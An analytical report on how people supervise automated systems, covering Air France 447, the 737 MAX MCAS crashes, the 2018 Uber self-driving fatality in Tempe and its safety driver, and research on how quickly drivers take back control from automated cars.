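Aviation authorities classified a complete loss of airspeed readings as "major", a category below the most severe. They assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then quickly diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. The BEA pointed out that a single shock can prevent both steps, because pilots who have lost control of the flight path have no attention left to diagnose the problem.

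In earlier incidents, crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had repeatedly failed to use the procedure, but their aircraft had not strayed far from the intended path. Air France, Airbus and the authorities concentrated on better probes and treated the existence of the procedure as enough to control the remaining risk, even though crews were not using it. After the accident, European test pilots reproduced the loss of airspeed readings in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. This is weak reassurance if the pilots knew what was coming, because surprise played a large part in the accident.

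Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. That exercise included none of the many failure messages that appeared during the accident, and neither man had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, and they knew the stalls were coming. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning.

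Inattention explains little of this. A loud alarm sounded at the failure, and the pilot flying, who had been thinking about the weather, took over immediately. But he and his colleague had no usable mental picture of what the aircraft was doing, and they could not form one while handling it so roughly. This fits well with Bainbridge's point that operators need time to build such a picture, but a single accident cannot show how a crew with more manual practice would have done.

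In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the Flight 447 crash and fined each company €225,000, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the "causal chain" in which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than the BEA, which lists the crew's inappropriate control inputs among the causes, but the BEA does not assign blame, whereas the court was ruling on responsibility. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

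### Which flying skills last

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that the effect of autopilot use on pilots is more specific than forgetting how to handle the controls, which is what Air France 447 might suggest. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and took away parts of the automation. A second pilot sat beside them and followed their instructions but offered no advice.

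The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan instruments and work the controls. Only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director all switched off. Yet when all 16 flew an arrival without the autopilot or flight director, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions and the assigned altitude on five. Their control of speed had declined more. In the busiest phase, climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when steering by the flight director, but only two of 32 without it.

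The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. In one part of the test, they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which tracks the route and changes to each new leg automatically. All had learned to navigate by beacons early in their training, but none still practised it. In another part, Casner and colleagues made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have identified the failures.

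| Task | Pilots who made the error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Recognising the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the approach | 6 |
| Not following a faulty altimeter off the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Not following a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 |
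| Not following false airspeed as far as a stall warning | 15 |

The pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The false-airspeed test most resembled the Air France failure. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the Air France pilot had not done, but only five added thrust. Half resolved the problem within two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines keep rehearsing the same few failures.

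About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the automation was flying, and 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that when the automation is flying, pilots stay in practice only if they follow its work in their heads. That explanation is reasonable, but the study had 16 pilots and no record of how well they had flown before, so it can neither rule out that weaker pilots daydream more nor measure how far any skill had faded.

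If Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day but lets the computer navigate is practicing the skill that fades more slowly. Regulators have since asked for both kinds of practice. The BEA called for regular training in high-altitude stalls and for simulator sessions that include real surprise. Since March 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to train in hand-flying with unreliable airspeed and in recovering from a full stall. In 2022 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also issued guidance on flight path management that encourages airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand. Neither the rules nor the guidance gives pilots much practice at handling a failure they have never seen.

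### What MCAS did on the 737 MAX

The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft were already flying by hand when their trouble began. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance.

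NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, describes the MCAS software as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could set it off, even if that sensor was faulty. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, even if the pilots had fully corrected the first movement. To end the repeated movements, the crew had to recognise a runaway stabiliser and flip two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor. They then adjusted the stabiliser by hand.

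Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off. His speed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew brought it back up. This happened more than 20 times in the final six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

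A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was adjusting its own stabiliser, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and then left it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and completed the flight. This shows that people can recover from the fault, although this crew did not recognise it immediately.

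Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had ordered an emergency change to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them after the second nose-down movement. But they had not first brought the aircraft back into balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact the electric motor was evidently working again, since it responded to two brief nose-up commands. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed even though the crew had found the right procedure, which suggests that diagnosing the problem was only part of the difficulty.

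### The alarms that Boeing left out of its tests

Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS operating when it should not as "major", meaning that it would be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. The rating determined how much protection the design needed. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would "take immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, and so to treat those forces as lasting a negligible time.

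Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the bad sensor that might have caused it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop, all signs of a stabiliser problem. A real sensor failure also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to MCAS whatever the underlying cause. But the crews also had to deal with the other effects of that cause, so the test measured how pilots handle a simpler emergency than the one the crews faced.

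None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing's assessment assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described this as a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what crews did, according to *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), from the aviation news outlet *AIN*. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, and the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, but the simulator test was flawed regardless of the success rate. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a given design.

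Air France 447 would have kept flying with gentle corrections and a little more thrust, but the crew's own inputs stalled it. The 737 MAX crews had to counter software that kept pushing the nose down, and they would have crashed sooner if they had done nothing. Better training and a clearer display might have saved the Air France flight. On the MAX, comparing the readings from two existing sensors could have removed the need for the pilots to intervene.

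But the two cases do not divide neatly into a failure of pilots and a failure of design. The BEA found that safety on Air France 447 had also depended on an expected response that crews did not reliably give. The NTSB drew a parallel between the cases because in both, a sensor fault set off many alerts that did not lead pilots to the right procedure. After Air France 447, the BEA had asked European regulators to study a dedicated warning for such faults. The authorities closed that recommendation in February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

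### What has changed since 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked for validated methods for testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

The changes to the MAX itself reduced the need for pilots to rescue it. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, operated only once for each high reading, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots also had to complete new simulator training.

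In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to write rules requiring safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times. The act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. Two later versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification when that deadline arrived, and in 2022 Congress exempted them, so the 737 family has kept an older alerting system of the kind the act was meant to phase out. In return for the exemption, Congress required other improvements to the MAX, including a way to silence a false stall warning.

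### Why airline flying is still so safe

Anyone who argues that people cannot supervise automation has to explain why airline flying became far safer during the decades when automation spread through the cockpit. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is roughly a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

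Automation deserves part of the credit, but engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and accident investigation improved over the same years, and the totals cannot separate their effects. The safety record also doesn't measure how often takeovers succeed. If an autopilot hands over rarely, and usually in calm conditions, flying can be extremely safe even when crews handle the hardest cases badly. Judging pilots as a fallback would require knowing how many difficult failures they faced and how many they resolved. The earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied provide some of this information. Crews mostly kept their aircraft on course, which is encouraging, but they misjudged the stall warning and did not use the procedure.

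Airline pilots also have advantages that most other supervisors of autonomous systems lack. They work in pairs, so one can fly while the other looks for the fault and checks the first one's work. On Air France 447, the second copilot noticed the climb but could not get it corrected, which shows that this protection weakens when the same event confuses both pilots. Airline pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, though only emergencies that someone has anticipated.

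An aircraft in cruise also usually has miles of empty air around it, so its crew can often spend minutes on a problem that a driver would have to solve in seconds. The Lion Air crew that survived needed that time, because they discovered the cutout switches only after several attempts to correct the aircraft. Air France 447 hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, but the continuous stall warning began after only about 46 seconds. Counting all the time until impact would therefore greatly overstate how long the crew had to act.

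Aviation also has the advantage of learning from failures, though successful rescues can interfere with this. After landing, the Lion Air captain who had counteracted MCAS told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft took off on its next flight with the sensor still giving wrong readings, and its new crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

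## The safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the only person on board was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed to watch the road and the automation and to take over in an emergency. Until the autumn of 2017, two people had supervised each test car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced Vasquez.

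### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, aiming to eventually reach Level 4. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a mapped route and was going about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing the streetlit road from the median, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
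| 6 | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown object; software predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path switches between staying still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
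| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first predicted to stay still and then to move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
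| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a crossing by tracking a person's movement.

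Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or a change in braking more abrupt than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The car did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

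The delay was only part of the problem. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of

a = v²/2d,

which here is about 8.4 m/s², or 0.86 g. Police estimated that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, so an instant emergency stop was just about possible on paper, ignoring the time brakes take to respond. But the software could not brake that hard, and under the 5 m/s³ limit it would have needed more than a second to reach even its own maximum. Without the delay, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

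### What the operator could expect the car to do

Uber's procedures required Vasquez to monitor the road and the software with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. An operator following that instruction would have left the car to avoid Herzberg for as long as it seemed able to.

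Vasquez had some reason to think it would. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had also sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. She could naturally have expected a similar alert before a collision, but in an emergency the car was designed to sound one only after the software had determined that it could not prevent the crash.

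The NTSB judged that the safety driver understood how the automation worked. Uber's training covered the system's limitations and included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, whom operators routinely encountered on the road. The NTSB does not say whether operators had learned about the one-second delay.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over, which removed one protection for pedestrians. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

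Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top of the system's speed range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly.

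Uber's test cars used to carry a second person, who sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded what the software did. Uber dropped that job about five months before the crash, after a tablet had made recording easier. Dropping it let Uber put more cars on the road. The NTSB pointed out that a second person could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention. Vasquez, the driver, had begun training for the passenger's job herself and switched to working alone in October 2017.

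### What the camera showed

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

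The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, objects that the board blamed Vasquez even though its own analysis had emphasised how much worse people perform when they supervise a car than when they drive it. This is a fair criticism of the time estimate, because a driver who sees someone in the road can brake immediately, but a supervisor may first wait to see whether the car will. Trials of takeover times suggest that such delays matter. The objection is weaker against the board's main finding, because Vasquez was looking away from the road rather than watching it and hesitating.

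The board called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and said it had found similar overreliance in crashes of privately owned cars with driver assistance. The vigilance decrement explains little here, since the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. Months of uneventful trips are a more likely influence, but her glances alone are not enough to establish that those trips caused her behaviour, because some people would watch a show at work anyway.

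Uber could have checked for phone use with the camera that faced every operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Finding that many with so little checking should have suggested that there were more. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

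The board's formal statement of probable cause begins with Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Working as a safety driver

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. The companies hired them for their driving experience. They had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years, many as taxi or gig drivers. Their main task was to keep judging whether the car could handle the situation ahead and to take over before any danger arose. The Level 4 cars did not prompt them to take over, so the drivers had to decide when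 to do so.

The safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed preferred to learn from practice, failures and colleagues rather than from theory and formal lessons. That is a sensible way to learn about common faults, but it gives a driver little idea of how the car will behave in an emergency that nobody on the team has met. Chu and colleagues also found that companies and drivers could disagree about when to take control, and that it was often unclear who was responsible when something went wrong. They concluded that safety drivers bear risks created earlier in development by people with more influence over the technology, and that these drivers have few chances to advance. The interviews took place in China four years after the Tempe crash, so they are not evidence about Uber's workplace, but they suggest that unclear responsibility is not limited to one company.

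### Who took the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a way to think about that problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, presented an earlier version of the paper in 2015, so the idea predates the Tempe crash. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

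Elish does not claim that a moral crumple zone forms in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, which technicians could learn of only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. The Tempe crash fits this pattern well, since within about a week the city's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

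Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so the criminal case is a harder test of her argument than she proposed. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. She also warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what someone in the driver's seat could have seen.

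The case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Street safety advocates objected that only the person behind the wheel faced charges, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). The charge carried at least a year in prison, as ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* notes. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

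The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber prohibited phone use, and Arizona law forbids drivers from watching video on a display. Her lawyers said that she had been reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, which its records contradict. Because of the plea, the dispute never went to trial. Vasquez was not watching the road in either case, but if her lawyers were right, Uber's working practices deserve more of the blame.

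Vasquez's rule-breaking explains why nobody saw a pedestrian who had been visible for several seconds, but not why one inattentive person was enough for the car to kill someone, or why Uber kept relying on a rule it knew operators were breaking. Elish's idea accounts for the uneven penalties, since the only person convicted had no say over the software, the emergency braking or the staffing. Its claim that the person blamed had little control fits less well, because Vasquez could have looked up. Uber also faced some consequences, as Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state and the company closed its Tempe operation. Blame can also shift over time, as it did in the Air France 447 case. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for the Tempe crash, but it is much harder to justify holding only her criminally responsible.

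### What test programmes changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Volvo's factory emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had changed its radar's frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Uber's software no longer delayed braking, and it could brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

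After the crash, Uber again put two people in each car, and neither could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The system would probably have caught Vasquez looking away long before the crash. It is less useful when a driver watches the road but doesn't follow what is happening well, a problem Willems and Truitt found in air traffic controllers monitoring traffic.

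Pennsylvania issued voluntary testing guidance in July 2018. The state asked companies to plan for operator fatigue and inattention and, above 25 mph, to have either a second person in the car or a lone operator with enhanced training. By late 2019, all six companies testing in the state had joined the scheme, and all used two operators. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require every company testing autonomous cars to submit a safety report, and that they evaluate those reports. It also recommended that Arizona review companies' safety plans before allowing tests. When the board published its findings in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, and another company could still have tested there just as Uber had.

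## Trials of drivers taking back control from an automated car

Even an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would have had only a few seconds to respond. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly people can take back control from the car. By the end of 2018 researchers had run more than a hundred experiments on this, most of them on Level 3 automation.

In a typical experiment, the driver sits in a simulator and reads, plays a game or does a memory task while the car drives itself. A crashed car blocks the lane ahead. A request to take over sounds a fixed time before the car would hit it (the time budget), and the driver has to brake or steer around the wreck. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each did nine such takeovers on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The request was three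 beeps and a message on the windscreen, and the time budget was seven seconds. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each request, the drivers watched a blue box move around a display and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position.

This set-up lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it makes taking over easier than it would be on the road. Each request came within a minute of the start of the drive, and the drivers had practised and knew a request was coming. The owner of a Level 3 car might get a first urgent request after weeks of smooth driving.

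### What counts as taking over

Researchers time several stages of a takeover. The clock starts at the request or, if there is none, when the hazard appears.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| First glance | The driver's eyes reach the road | The driver may look away again |
| Hands on the wheel | A hand touches the wheel | The driver may not steer |
| First control action | The driver steers, brakes or presses a button; many studies require 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent of brake travel | The action may be too weak, too violent or wrong |
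| Stable control | The car is back in steady manual driving | Researchers have no agreed threshold |
| Crash | The car touches the obstacle | A near miss counts as a success |

Studies usually measure takeover time only up to the driver's first control action, which is easy to record but makes drivers seem quicker to deal with a hazard than they are. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) timed the rest of the manoeuvre for 38 drivers in a simulator. After their first control action, drivers with no other task needed an average of 15 more seconds to get clear of a pedestrian who had walked into the road, and 8.6 seconds to get clear of a crashed car.

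Drivers also keep looking away from the road after taking over. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) found that, in tests on public roads, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. Some of the glances away had a purpose, such as checking the instrument panel, but a driver looking at the panel can still miss a car braking ahead.

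A fast first action can be a bad sign. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Some drivers never respond, and because they have no takeover time, researchers leave them out of the average. An experiment in which one driver in 20 failed to respond before crashing could therefore have the same mean takeover time as one in which every driver responded.

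### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry. Individual drivers vary more, since each figure is an average.

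To find out what makes people slower, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Handheld device, compared with none | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
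| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The results for traffic and sound come from five or fewer experiments each, so they are less certain than the others. Age had no consistent effect, although some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, which allows for several influences at once. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request and a visual task, the model reduces to

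T = 2.15 × e^(0.231h + 0.182r),

where T is the mean takeover time in seconds, h is 1 if the driver is holding a device and 0 if not, and r is 1 if the driver has to take other road users into account. A phone in the hand raises the estimate from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. Traffic alone raises it to 2.58 seconds, and the two together to 3.25. The phone costs less here than in the table, probably because this is an urgent case and people hurry when they have to.

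Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment at 60 km/h, they took a mean of 2.1 seconds when they had three seconds available, 3.0 when they had seven and 3.5 when they had 11. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they think they need to. Drivers with more time sensibly check the mirrors and shift in their seats first. The pooled mean of 2.72 seconds therefore reflects both ability and choice, and a designer cannot treat it as a fixed property of people.

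How much time should the car give? Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets of between five and 15 seconds. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

In the ten experiments where a buffer could be calculated, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, for a total budget of nearly nine seconds. The researchers expect results to get worse again if the budget is much too long, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. This guess is reasonable, but they have not yet fitted a curve to data.

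The evidence for the nine-second figure is also weaker than it seems. In eight of the 11 experiments that their review tabulates, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that tests only four and seven seconds can show that drivers do better with seven, but they might still need longer.

### From seconds to metres

At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second. The pooled mean takeover time is 2.72 seconds, so the car travels 91 metres before the driver first brakes or steers. In one of the experiments in the 2026 review, the slowest takeover took 6.7 seconds, during which a car at this speed would travel 223 metres.

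Suppose the time budget is seven seconds, the value that researchers have used most for distracted drivers. The obstacle is then 233 metres away when the request sounds. The average driver has about 143 metres left after the first action and can stop by braking at 3.9 m/s², which is firm but well within what a car can do. The slow driver has 10 metres left. That driver has taken over within the budget and will almost certainly crash. (Drivers in that experiment had ten seconds, and the slowest might have hurried with only seven.)

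Braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, stops a car travelling at 120 km/h in 69 metres. A driver who only brakes therefore has to start within 4.9 seconds of the request, about two seconds before the time budget runs out. Steering can take less room, but the driver has to know that the next lane is free.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide which time budget is safe. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and experiments with a few dozen alert volunteers include hardly any of these. The averages still give some indication of how slow the slowest responses are, because groups with a longer mean takeover time also tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82).

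### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Pipkorn notes that simulators often get the direction of an effect right but not its size. A simulator may not reproduce the visual cues drivers use to judge whether an object ahead is moving, or the forces they use to judge how hard the car is turning. People in a simulator also know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to take over or more willing to take risks. More elaborate simulators did not give reliably different takeover times in the pooled data, but that comparison doesn't test the effect of danger, because no simulator is dangerous.

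Repetition has the opposite effect, shortening the measured takeover times. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers are about one second faster on their second takeover. Drivers may well take longer to respond to their first request on a real motorway than the pooled mean suggests.

Takeover times in real cars are lower still, though they are hard to compare with those from simulators. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with a mean time of 1.14 seconds. The people taking over were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the difference doesn't show that simulators exaggerate takeover time.

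### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Volvo researchers tested 76 drivers in a real car on a test track near Gothenburg and gave them no request to take back control. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported how many of them crashed. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of the same drivers to establish when each one reacted.

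The drivers supervised a Volvo XC90 for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which seemed to work almost perfectly. Beforehand, 60 drivers had classroom training and the other 16 had written instructions. Both groups learned that the system had limits, that they had to watch the road as in normal driving, and that they would have to step in for hazards such as potholes or objects in the lane. The instrument panel displayed a message to look ahead if they looked away too long or too often. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

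At the end of the drive, each driver came upon either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car standing in the lane. Drivers could first see the object as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then blocked their view until it swerved out of the lane, when the object was about three seconds and 60 metres away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

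Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. They reacted later at every stage than the drivers who avoided it, and some never put their hands on the wheel. The rule about keeping hands on the wheel did not change how drivers responded. Drivers looked surprised earlier when the object was the dummy car than when it was the bag, but they did not steer earlier.

Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and 95 percent of them said afterwards that they had expected it to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that a supervisor who looks at a threat with both hands on the wheel may still not understand that they need to act. The instructions had told these drivers what the car couldn't do, but half an hour of flawless driving seems to have given them a different mental model. The result supports Visual Expert's objection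 to the NTSB's time estimate for the Tempe crash.

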